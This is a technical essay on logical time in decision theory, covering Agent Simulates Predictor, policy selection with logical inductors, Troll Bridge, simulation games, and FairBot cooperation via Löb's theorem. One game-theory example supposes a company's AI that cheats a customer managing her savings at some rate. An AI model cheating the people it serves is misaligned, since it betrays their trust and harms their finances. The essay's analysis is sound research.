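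Dai asked what that player would do against an opponent that based its throw on the first googolplex digits of pi, if only the opponent could calculate them. An agent can't use a rule for responding if it can't work out what it is responding to, so Dai concluded that the order does depend on the ability to simulate. Yudkowsky granted that the side with more computing power might win a game of pure conflict in which neither side has access to private or random information. He then asked about a tournament in which every program can read its opponent's code, has exactly 100 million steps to run, has no source of randomness, and is penalized for failing to choose a throw. Dai's solution was to start from an arbitrary number, scramble it repeatedly with a standard cryptographic function until time had almost run out, and use the result to pick the throw. An opponent can read this code but doesn't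 have time to run it and then respond. Neither program can predict the other, so simulation gives no order between them.

This exchange suggests that each of them was partly right. Computing power limits which responses an agent can make, and the agent's rule determines which of those it makes. To follow, a driver has to be able to predict the other driver and be willing to Swerve.

The phrase "would have decided differently" creates a deeper problem for the dependence account. A program that uses no randomness has exactly one possible output for a given input, so it is logically impossible for it to return another. Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible premise a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways of making sense of counterpossibles in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

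One way to work out what follows from an agent's choice is to draw a diagram like that of timeless decision theory (TDT), with a node for each algorithm, then change the agent's node and trace the effects. This requires recognising when two programs run the same algorithm, even if they are written in different programming languages or their code is disguised. An opponent that copies the agent 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise is harder still to represent, because the diagram has to show that its choice depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. It is also unclear how a change should affect programs that never refer to the agent's algorithm but act on an imperfect model of it, as most programs that try to predict an opponent do.

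The other way is to search for proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action would lead to each one, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, the agent finds no proof that it can exploit the copy but does find one that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, so it cooperates.

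In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program whose options are High, Med and Low. High is best, but the program always returns Low. Since arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, it also proves that if the program returned Med, the best outcome would follow. An agent using the proof method to find the program's best option could therefore settle on Med. A technical result rules out this mistake when the agent applies the method to itself, but not when it analyses other programs.

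Chicken has the same problem. If a program always goes Straight, the assumption that it Swerved is false, and from that assumption one can prove both that its opponent would have gone Straight and that its opponent would have Swerved. This program is the clearest example of a logical first mover, yet this kind of proof can't show that anything depends on its choice.

### Order of proof

In 2018 Abram Demski, who works on decision theory and logical uncertainty, described an idea he and several others had been calling logical time. He offered it as an informal aid to intuition and asked readers not to take it too seriously. Anyone who proves mathematical truths has to do so in some order, because some follow from others, even though the truths themselves are timeless.

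He gave the example of a chess player who is thinking of moving a bishop. The player imagines how the game would continue, sees that it ends in a loss a few moves later, and leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody plays the imagined game on a board, but the real move depends on its outcome, so the real game is logically later than the imagined one.

Demski's other example is Parfit's Hitchhiker, with the driver played by Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his research on facial expressions. Ekman has learned how faces relate to behaviour by studying other people, and he can judge the hitchhiker because the hitchhiker's mind works much like theirs. In Demski's picture, a fact much earlier in logical time connects expressions with behaviour. Ekman's judgement relies on this connection, and the hitchhiker's decision about whether to pay conforms to it.

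An agent that predicts something is trying to be logically later than the thing it predicts, so two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later. Demski warned that this may be unwise, because in a game like Chicken each agent would, in a sense, rather be earlier. A driver that puts great effort into predicting the other may learn only that it has to Swerve.

To make the picture more exact, Demski imagined a machine that proves every theorem in some order, such as shortest proof first. The logical time of a fact is its place in that order. Suppose the shortest proof that B goes Straight takes 100 lines, and the shortest proof that A Swerves takes 1,000 because it first has to establish what B does. B's decision comes earlier, and A takes it as given. But the machine also puts unrelated facts in order. If two programs never examine each other and one has a longer calculation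 to do, its result may come later without depending on the other's.

The order also depends on the axioms. A system that assumes more can often prove the same fact in fewer steps. To show that a program returns Straight, an agent with weak axioms may have to follow a million steps of its calculation, while an agent with a stronger axiom may prove it in a few lines from a general principle. An agent's position in logical time therefore has two dimensions: how long a proof it can search for and how strong its axioms are.

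Two agents can each be later than the other in one of these dimensions. Suppose A can search through very long proofs but has weak axioms, and B can search only through short proofs but has strong axioms. A can predict B by reproducing its whole search. B could never go through A's search, but it may have a short proof of what A will conclude. Each can then predict the other. However, A can't see that B's prediction depends on A's choice, because B's conclusion has a short proof in A's logic and A therefore treats it as already fixed. Demski pointed out that an outside observer can see that agents would do better if they acted as though they controlled the predictor.

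*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* analyses an idealised case of a variant of Newcomb's problem. One side has the axioms of set theory, which are stronger than those of arithmetic. The other starts from arithmetic but can also use every true statement that all numbers have some property, provided a computer can check the property for any given number. The side with set theory can't match the other's deductions, but it can prove that each statement that matters in the game is true exactly when the other side can prove it. It therefore knows that the other side's prediction will be correct, even though it can't repeat the calculation. This kind of trust isn't always possible. According to a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent in a related model doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent.

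### Logical induction

Demski thought that a theory of logical uncertainty could reduce the two dimensions to one. He had in mind logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 90 cents represents a probability of 90 percent. A slow process keeps proving theorems while traders look for wrong prices. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each once the proof came out. A logical inductor is a series of daily prices that lets no trader make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, provided that the trader's strategy doesn't take too long to compute.

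A logical inductor's prices must reflect any pattern an efficient trader could find. The inductor can therefore learn what a program will do before it has time to run the program.

Suppose the Chicken programs B1, B2, B3 and so on all go Straight. They are quick to write down but take longer and longer to run, so the result for the *n*th program arrives only on day *f*(*n*), which may be far later than day *n*. If the inductor kept pricing "the *n*th program goes Straight" below, say, 95 cents on day *n*, a trader could buy a share, wait for the program to finish, make at least 5 cents and repeat. The profits would have no limit, so the price must approach $1. Eventually, the inductor is almost certain by day *n* of a result it could not calculate until day *f*(*n*). Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims, which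 often came without proofs, after checking enough of them.

An inductor can come to trust stronger axioms in a similar way. If set theory is consistent, an inductor that works from Peano arithmetic becomes almost certain that set theory has no contradiction with a proof shorter than some limit, and that limit can grow as fast as any computable function. Set theory can prove the true result of any program that eventually finishes, so if it also proved a false result, it would contradict itself. The inductor therefore has reason to rely on set theory's conclusions about what such a program does, without assuming set theory's axioms. With enough experience it can make up for weaker axioms, which is why Demski wrote that computation time and logical strength were then more or less the same.

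The theorem covers less than his remark might suggest. It concerns only contradictions up to a certain length, and the inductor never becomes certain that set theory, or even arithmetic, is consistent in general. It also applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical, and they have no good bounds on how long it takes to learn. Logical induction gives a reason to think the two dimensions can eventually merge, but it doesn't determine which of two particular programs is earlier today.

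An early predictor can forecast a late agent if similar agents settle into a reliable pattern in similar situations. An inductor that has run for a fairly short time can learn that pattern and predict an agent that uses much more computing power. The prediction can still be wrong, because the only certain way to find out what a program does is to run it. Demski concluded that the late agent's decision always adds a little information. He saw the same risk of error in stronger axioms, since a new axiom might introduce a contradiction.

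In Chicken, a small risk of error hardly affects the follower's choice. If A is 99 percent sure that B will go Straight, A's expected payoff is 1.02 for Swerving and 0.04 for going Straight.

B's gain from choosing is less clear. If A reads B's code, a different decision by B leads to a different forecast. But if A judges B by a pattern among similar programs, one unusual decision by B may come too late to change A's forecast. A then Swerves either way, and B gets 4 by going Straight as expected or 3 by Swerving this once. The pattern is logically first here, and it benefits B only because B's own decision fits it. Similarly, Ekman judges the hitchhiker by what people with that face tend to do, which a single traveller can't change at the last moment.

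### Facts that are neither before nor after

Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, proposed a picture of logical time in which the world is a network of facts joined by arrows, with the agent at one point in it. A fact is in the agent's past if a path of arrows leads from the fact to the agent, and in its future if a path leads from the agent to the fact. Otherwise the fact is neither before nor after the agent, and the two are *space-like separated*, a term from physics for events too far apart for light to travel from one to the other. Someone computing everything in the world could work out such a fact before or after the agent's decision without changing either.

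Garrabrant thought that ordinary probability was suited only to facts that are in neither an agent's past nor its future. An agent observes its past and controls its future, and the standard arguments for probability assume that believing something doesn't affect whether it is true. His example of a fact in one's future was the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence", which is true if the agent gives it a probability of 0.4 and false if the agent gives it 0.6. A logical inductor has to assign probabilities to sentences like this, and Garrabrant suspected that this was why it didn't seem entirely Bayesian to him, meaning that it didn't treat beliefs as ordinary probabilities. A commenter on *Bayesian probability is for things that are space like* added that people deal with such facts all the time, since a belief such as "I am confident" can help make itself true.

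Another reader objected that detectives and historians use probability to reason about the past. Garrabrant had partly anticipated this. In his sense, an event isn't in an agent's past if it affected neither what the agent sees nor how it reasons, even if it happened yesterday. When an agent has observed only part of a fact, he wanted to separate that part from the rest, though he admitted this might not always be possible.

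His idea helps explain when the usual analysis of Chicken applies. That analysis finds the randomised equilibrium by having each driver treat *p*, the probability that the other goes Straight, as fixed while comparing its own choices. This makes sense if neither choice affects the other. But if the other driver will read the first driver's code and respond, *p* is 0 if the first driver goes Straight and 1 if it Swerves. Going Straight then yields 4 and Swerving yields 1, so the first driver has no reason to randomise.

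The picture doesn't show how to draw the arrows, though, and they are hard to infer from data. Judea Pearl developed methods for inferring causes from statistics. In AXRP's podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant said that his favorite part of Pearl's work had no real place for variables that determine one another, and that inference was much weaker in the parts that allowed them. A program's output and an exact simulation of it are such variables. They always match, so we can't tell from the match alone which depends on which.

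### A fact about the agents or about the model

Some facts about logical order seem to belong to the programs themselves. For example, anyone who reads programs A and B can see that A runs B's code and uses the result, while B never inspects A. Chess players who act on imagined games are a similar case.

Designers can also build an order into a system. *Declarative distributed algorithms as axiomatic theories in three-valued modal logic over semitopologies* (2025) uses axioms, instead of the usual step-by-step description, to describe procedures that let networks of computers reach agreement. The axioms contain a logical time in which a broadcast comes before an echo, an echo before a "ready" message, and that message before delivery. The paper treats this order as the real one and the sequence of computer steps as a side effect of running the procedure. The participants in these procedures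 all follow rules written for the group, whereas two drivers in open-source Chicken usually have different designers, each of whom would like the other's program to wait.

When two programs reason about each other, which one moves logically first depends at least partly on how someone models them. An order based on proof length depends on the choice of axioms, and one based on dependence requires counterpossibles, which here are claims about what would follow if a program's output were different. Demski acknowledged that logical time adds nothing formal to a theory of these claims. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that such a theory was available and weren't sure its questions were meaningful. Until someone supplies one, it seems premature to assume that every pair of programs has an order that a clever enough agent could discover.

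Agents that want to use logical time with each other also have to agree on it. One of the first people to use the term explained its appeal with a hitchhiker whom Ekman has just caught lying. Promising again won't earn the hitchhiker a second chance, because a moment ago they had to lie. They have to show that they have since learned from what happens to travellers who don't pay, and that further thought during the ride won't change their mind. Showing this might be easy if both used the same notion of logical time and knew it, but agents may be unable to do so or have no incentive to. For example, two programs playing Chicken could list the same proofs in different orders. Each might then find its own decision earlier in its own list, expect the other to take that decision as given, and go Straight.

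## How the weaker reasoner can win

If an agent's place in the logical order depends partly on how much it can compute, extra computing power can leave it with less money. In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which a powerful agent gets $1,000 and a weaker one gets $1,000,000, even though neither has a competitor. Vladimir Slepnev posted the problem online in 2011 with a formal model, and it became known as Agent Simulates Predictor.

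### Agent Simulates Predictor

Box A again holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it expects the agent to take B alone. The predictor is too weak to run the agent's program, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute. The agent runs updateless decision theory (UDT) and has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole program.

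The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted. The agent then gives that prediction a probability of 1 whichever act it is considering. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more under either prediction, so it takes both. The predictor can't reproduce the simulation, but it can follow this argument, which holds whatever the simulation shows. It therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent accurately simulated a predictor that correctly expected it to take both boxes.

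An agent with the same theory but too little computing power to simulate the predictor does better. It doesn't know what the predictor did and expects the prediction to match its own choice, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000.

UDT fails here because the agent sets aside only its observations when it compares policies. If box B were made of glass, seeing the contents would not change the agent's choice, because it would still follow the policy that looked best beforehand. But the agent uses every mathematical fact it can work out, including the output of the predictor's program, so calculating the contents does change its choice.

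### Where the proof goes wrong

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes an agent that solves the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can read the code of the whole problem, including the line in which the predictor runs the agent's own program to decide whether to fill box B. It also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether a statement has a proof. For each act, the agent looks for a payoff that provably follows from taking it, then takes the act with the highest payoff. If the agent takes one box, the line that runs its program returns "one box", so box B is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. Taking both boxes would leave box B empty and yield only $1,000, so the agent takes one.

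The agent also needs this rule: if it ever finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, they then can't prove in advance that the agent won't take one box. Such a proof would let the agent derive any payoff from taking one box, because anything follows from a false premise.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models Agent Simulates Predictor with a predictor that looks for a proof of what the agent will do instead of running the agent's program. The predictor uses the axioms of set theory and searches all proofs up to a certain length. It fills box B only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent has the weaker axioms of Peano arithmetic but can search proofs of any length. Like the proof-searching agent described earlier, it tries the possible payoffs from best to worst,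 starting at $1,001,000.

Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can go through it step by step and prove how it ends. Suppose it ends with box B empty. The agent can then prove that taking both boxes brings $1,000 and that taking only box B brings nothing. It goes wrong about taking only box B because it proved that the box was empty without assuming anything about its own act, then kept that fact while supposing that it takes only box B. The predictor's search might have ended differently in that case. The agent finds no proof that taking only box B brings $1,000,000, so it takes both.

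The predictor has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes. If box B is full, the agent will prove that taking both brings $1,001,000 and take both. If box B is empty, the agent will prove that taking both brings $1,000, find nothing better, and again take both. The predictor therefore leaves box B empty. A causal decision theorist gives the same argument for taking both boxes, but holds the contents fixed because the act can't cause them to change, whereas this agent holds them fixed because it has calculated them.

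The same post then swaps the two sides' resources. Now the predictor uses arithmetic with no limit on proof length, while the agent uses set theory but can search only for proofs up to a certain length. Set theory proves that arithmetic never proves a falsehood about what a program returns. The agent's search is finite, so arithmetic can verify its result step by step. The agent can therefore prove, quite quickly, that it takes one box if and only if the predictor will find a proof that it does, and hence that taking one box brings $1,000,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box. As in the idealised case described earlier, the agent can trust the prediction without calculating it.

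A commenter on Slepnev's version asked whether an agent could prove that relying on any proof above a certain length would leave it with only $1,000. The reply was that it could, but that the existing theory gave it no way to act on the discovery. Finding the long proof does no harm by itself, but the agent would then have to ignore it, and its program had no rule for ignoring a proof.

### Is the problem possible?

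The proof version shows that the problem is consistent, because it specifies two programs and works out what each returns. Some readers thought the problem contradicted itself, because the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent treats the prediction as unaffected by that choice. The agent may be wrong to treat it that way, but a program can make that mistake without any contradiction in the problem.

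Another objection was that the predictor has an unfair advantage. It knows that the agent's axioms are sound, while the agent can't prove the same about the predictor's. Giving each side an axiom that the other is consistent would not fix this, because both sets of axioms would then be inconsistent. Someone else pointed out that the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision, since a predictor can follow an agent that reasons in general terms but not one that runs a long simulation. On this view, Agent Simulates Predictor is one of the problems that reward a particular algorithm. Yudkowsky had already excluded such problems from his claims for timeless decision theory (TDT), which may excuse the theory, though the agent still receives only $1,000.

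A later commenter doubted that a much weaker predictor could be reliable. The agent could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicted, so the predictor is reliable only if the agent chooses not to. The agent would also need a way to learn that the predictor gets things right on the first attempt. Neither objection rules out an agent whose general approach is easy to predict even though its calculations are not.

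### A stronger player in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Drescher said he distilled his problem from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dai and others had discussed. Dai first described his version in 2009 and restated it in a January 2011 note, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In Dai's version, two UDT agents play the game once. Both know that A must decide within 10^100 computation steps, while B has 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s.

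B tries to work out what would happen if it cooperated and if it defected. With so many steps available, it is likely to come across a complete run of A's program, which proves what A's move is. B then treats that move as fixed. With the payoffs from Dai's three-program game, defecting gets B 6 instead of 5 if A cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if A defected, so B defects. A can't simulate B, but it can foresee this reasoning, so it defects too. Each gets 1, whereas two identical agents with equal time would have cooperated and got 5 each. Dai called this "unintentional simulation", because B does not set out to simulate A and would have been better off if it hadn't.

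B's extra power hurts both players here. In other games, the weaker player gains what the stronger one loses. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* repeats Slepnev's example of a human playing against a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. An agent that knows the human's number does best by writing 10 minus that number. A human who expects this can write 9, and the agent then writes 1.

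Dai asked Yudkowsky why TDT led to such "stupid winners", though he wondered whether he sounded like someone who takes both boxes and complains that foolish people keep getting the million. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had yet shown to his satisfaction that it did. He still held that extra power should not harm a rational agent. If an agent regretted having that power, he took this as a sign that the agent's theory would recommend replacing itself.

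In a later discussion, Nate Soares asked how to deal with the apparent logical first-mover advantage of agents with less computing power. Vanessa Kosoy proposed separating the program that chooses a policy, which she called the precursor, from the successor that carries it out. To estimate how well each policy would do, the precursor uses only about as much computing power as it has itself, even if the successor will have far more. If the predictor is at least as strong as the precursor, the precursor can choose a successor that reasons the same way as the predictor, and the successor wins.

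Kosoy's answer made Yudkowsky's principle more precise. Extra power need not harm an agent that decides how to use it before using any of it. But the proposal relied on estimates of each policy's consequences, and Kosoy admitted that these were so far "mostly wishful thinking". Soares therefore thought the proposal missed the central difficulty of how to reason from a false premise.

### Choosing a policy early

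Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) obtains the missing estimates from a logical inductor, the market in mathematical statements described above. An agent with time to run the market until day *n* first runs it until an earlier day, *f*(*n*), and uses that day's prices to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list. A policy is a program that takes the prices on day *n* and returns an act. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, runs the market until day *n*, and does what the policy prescribes. Occasionally it picks a policy at random instead, to gain experience of policies it would otherwise avoid.

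In a version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor runs the same market as the agent until a day between *f*(*n*) and *n*. It can't repeat the agent's full calculation, but it can repeat the agent's choice of policy. When the agent makes that choice, it doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, but it has learned from similar cases that such predictors are usually right. The market therefore gives "box B is full" a high price conditional on the agent choosing to take one box. By day *n* the agent can calculate what is in the box, but its policy is to take one box anyway.

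The agent's best policy depends on the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 percent likely to take only that box. The agent can then take only box B just over 95 percent of the time, take both boxes otherwise, and average almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by that probability, the agent should always take only box B, because each extra percentage point adds $10,000 to box B and costs the agent only $10 from box A.

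The same method handles counterfactual mugging when a digit of pi replaces the coin. The agent agrees to pay the $100 if it picks its policy before it can calculate the digit. Demski also considers an agent whose creator examined its code and ran it only because it would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but never having existed would be worse. If it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it plants the flowers. This fails if the agent can already infer from its starting information about itself that someone has run it.

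An agent can't get the same result just by searching for shorter proofs. A short search in arithmetic may keep the agent from learning what the predictor did, but it doesn't give the agent a proof that the predictor is right. An early market can assign a high probability to the predictor being right without such a proof.

Dai proposed his own repair, UDT2, in the 2011 note as a response to unintentional simulation. Slepnev mentioned that year that Dai had a tentative theory that solved Agent Simulates Predictor. But when Dai reposted the note, he wrote that he was "not very happy with it currently".

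Demski was less confident about the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought a plausible policy was for an agent to cooperate slightly more often than it expects the other player to. Two agents that both did this would move towards full cooperation, but either could gain by cooperating slightly less, so this pair of policies is not an equilibrium. He also expected the outcome to change dramatically if the agents chose their policies at different stages.

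Policy selection also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. The agent can prove that if it had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and so crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the claim. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and doesn't cross, although it could have crossed safely by deciding to. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the problem, because the first stage grows with *n* and eventually becomes long enough for the agent to find the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail but was fairly sure of it.

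### How long the first stage should last

The first stage must be long enough for the agent to form reasonable beliefs, but short enough that it has not yet learned the fact it needs to ignore. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that ends this stage too late already knows the prediction and takes both boxes. An agent that ends it too early may not have learned that predictors tend to be right, or even what the boxes contain, and could choose a bad policy.

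No single length works for every problem, because the fact to be ignored can be easier to calculate in some problems than in others. If the digit of pi in counterfactual mugging is the tenth instead of the billionth, the agent has to choose its policy much earlier, when its other beliefs are less reliable. Demski accepted this trade-off. His results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, not where to stop in a particular case. He called the method a "dirty trick" for this reason, though he thought it solved more problems at once than any other trick he knew of.

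Richard Ngo, commenting on Demski's post, asked why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. But someone would then have to choose how long that stage lasts. The reply was that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

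A similar regress came up in 2009 in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai considered a rule under which an AI does whatever its creator, given unlimited time, would have entered for that situation in an enormous table. The AI would then judge its options from an earlier point of view, much as it would under policy selection. Another commenter thought that if a second agent had made the creator, the AI might have to use that agent's beliefs instead. The same argument would apply again if a third agent had made the second.

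More broadly, Demski concluded that someone outside the problem can test what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently by swapping in another agent and seeing how the result changes. The agent itself can only go back to what it believed when it knew less and ask what seemed to follow from each policy. The answer depends on where it stopped thinking, and he saw nothing to mark any stopping point as the correct one. Picking a policy also binds the agent, which can't then consider whether another would be better unless the policy allows it. Choosing when to stop thinking is harder still when other agents are making the same choice.

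### When simulation helps and when it hurts

Ordinary game theory can test part of Yudkowsky's principle without settling what a false premise implies. In the Commitment Game, an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a player can be worse off for being able to simulate the other. The row player can simulate, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
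| **Row plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column plays L, which gives it more than R whatever Row does. Row responds with D and gets 2, and Column gets 1. Now suppose Column expects Row to simulate it. If Column plays L, Row will play D and Column will get 1, but if Column plays R, Row will play U and Column will get 2. Column therefore switches to R, and Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

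This can happen even if simulating doesn't lower Row's payoff and Row can choose not to do it. The old equilibrium, in which Row doesn't simulate, still exists, but there is also a new one. If simulating lowers Row's payoff by 0.1, then in one equilibrium Row simulates half the time and otherwise plays U, while Column plays R 95 percent of the time. Row's expected payoff is then 0.95 and Column's is 2. As in Chicken, having the option not to simulate helps Row only if Column believes Row won't simulate.

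In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never hurt the simulator or help the player being simulated. Suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. The simulator loses an average of 0.8 per game without simulation, but wins every time if it can simulate for free.

Both players can gain when only distrust keeps them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues define a class of trust games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit. They prove that, apart from some games with ties, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both than any in the original game. The customer deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings is in such a game. If the price of simulation falls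 from $7,000 to $1,000, she still simulates five times in six, but the AI cheats 1 percent of the time instead of 7 percent, and her average gain rises from $16,250 to $23,750.

Newcomb's problem resembles these games, with the predictor as the simulator. The chooser benefits from being predictable because the predictor puts the million in the box only if it expects the chooser to take that box alone. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the chooser can also simulate the predictor, so the predictor expects it to take both boxes and leaves out the million.

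Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another of the paper's examples, two people can start a business that would earn each of them 100. One partner would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The other has almost no chance of guessing it and would go to jail for a wrong guess, so the arrangement is safe. But if the second partner could easily simulate the first's choice of password, the second would steal the money. The first expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

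In some games, the players benefit only if simulating lowers the simulator's payoff, but not by too much. Kovařík and colleagues prove that there is unlikely to be an efficient method for deciding, in every game, whether simulation adds an equilibrium that both players like at least as much as every equilibrium of the original game. But in most games where simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly, the equilibria are easy to find, so the players can check a particular case.

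A simulator that didn't have to play its best response could do better in some of these games. In the Commitment Game, Row could regain its payoff of 2 if Column knew that Row would play D no matter what the simulation showed, since Column's best response would then be L. But Column could also be a program that always plays R, and if Row still plays D, both get 0.

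## Can both agents move at the same logical moment?

Dai suggested that the less capable of two programs moves logically first. Yudkowsky replied that both players in a game like Chicken want to move first. He took this as a strong argument that neither will, and that no fixed order of decisions can settle such games. He suggested that the players might randomise instead, as they do when they have to choose at the same time, but he hadn't worked the idea out.

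The inference is weaker than it seems, because both drivers in Chicken want to be the one who goes Straight, and one of them does in two of the game's three equilibria. To find out whether two programs can choose without either going first, we need pairs of programs whose choices depend on each other without a contradiction or an endless loop. Several kinds of such pairs exist, and all of them avoid the regress in which A predicts B predicting A. It is less clear whether they help the drivers decide who swerves.

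### Equal computing budgets

Dai's entry for the rock-paper-scissors tournament comes closest to having two programs move at once. It repeatedly scrambles a number with SHA-512 until its time has almost run out. Dai thought a shortcut was very unlikely to exist until the number of rounds approached 2^256, when the results might start to repeat.

The code determines both throws, but each program has to treat the other's throw as if it were random, so neither can expect a payoff above 0.

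The same method works in Chicken if the program goes Straight when the final number is odd and Swerves when it is even. An opponent that can't tell which move the program will make does equally well with either choice, so two of these programs play the randomised equilibrium that Yudkowsky had in mind, in which they sometimes crash.

This depends on the budgets being equal. If one program had twice as many steps, it could work out what the other will do and play the best response, and each program's expected payoff would be 2.5. But the designer of the slower program could do better by submitting a program that always goes Straight, which would get 4.

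A game between fully transparent programs may have no equilibrium. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The players are programs that act only on what they can prove about each other and can't randomise. For any finite set of these programs, someone can write another that predicts and beats them all. Even if a designer picks a program at random from a long list, the opponent can still find one that wins almost every time. If the programs themselves can randomise, it is an equilibrium for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

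In games of pure conflict, each program needs something the other can't predict. Hiding its choice is less useful when both could gain from cooperating, because a program has no reason to cooperate with an opponent whose choice it can't connect to its own.

### Comparing source code

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee independently described a program that cooperates in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without predicting anything. It reads the opponent's source code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. A standard programming technique lets a program refer to its own text, so the comparison is easy.

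With the payoffs from Dai's three-program game, two CliqueBots get 5 each. A designer who submits anything else against a CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. Neither designer can gain by switching, so the two programs form a *program equilibrium*, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. The pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which designers choose programs, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

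Neither CliqueBot goes logically first. Each one's choice depends on whether the two programs' texts match, which the designers settled when they submitted the programs. But this only works if both designers submit exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, would make the original defect against the altered copy. The first two versions of CliqueBot would have defected against each other for the same reason. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* reports that Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee used the notation of recursion theory, a branch of mathematics.

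A designer could give the program a list of acceptable partners. The designers would then have to anticipate each other's programs, and any two programs that weren't on each other's lists would defect.

### Proofs that make themselves true

A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

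When FairBot plays another FairBot, both cooperate. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to allow mutual defection too. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate using Löb's theorem, the 1955 result that also explains why Demski's agent doesn't cross Troll Bridge.

For any statement C, let □C mean that C has a proof in a given system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove □C → C, it can also prove C. So even a trustworthy system can prove □C → C only for statements it can already prove.

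To apply the theorem, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and let B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
2. If the combined statement "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately.
3. By step 1, both FairBots then cooperate. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. The system can prove everything up to this point, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove "A and B".

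Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both do.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though neither seems to have a reason to cooperate before the other does. The proof of Löb's theorem explains why. It uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both FairBots cooperate." Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both cooperate, and FairBots that find such a proof do cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. This is Ψ itself, so we have proved Ψ, and both FairBots therefore cooperate. The argument does not require following one program's predictions of the other through endless levels.

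FairBots can use different programming languages and even different axioms, as long as the steps above can be proved from either set of axioms. Barasz and colleagues extend the result to a whole class of programs that act only on what they can prove about how an opponent behaves towards them and towards certain simpler programs. Although the actions of any two programs in this class depend on each other, logic allows exactly one outcome, and anyone can work it out from the programs' rules.

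The outcome depends on what each program does when it finds no proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare FairBot to a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of the second program defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

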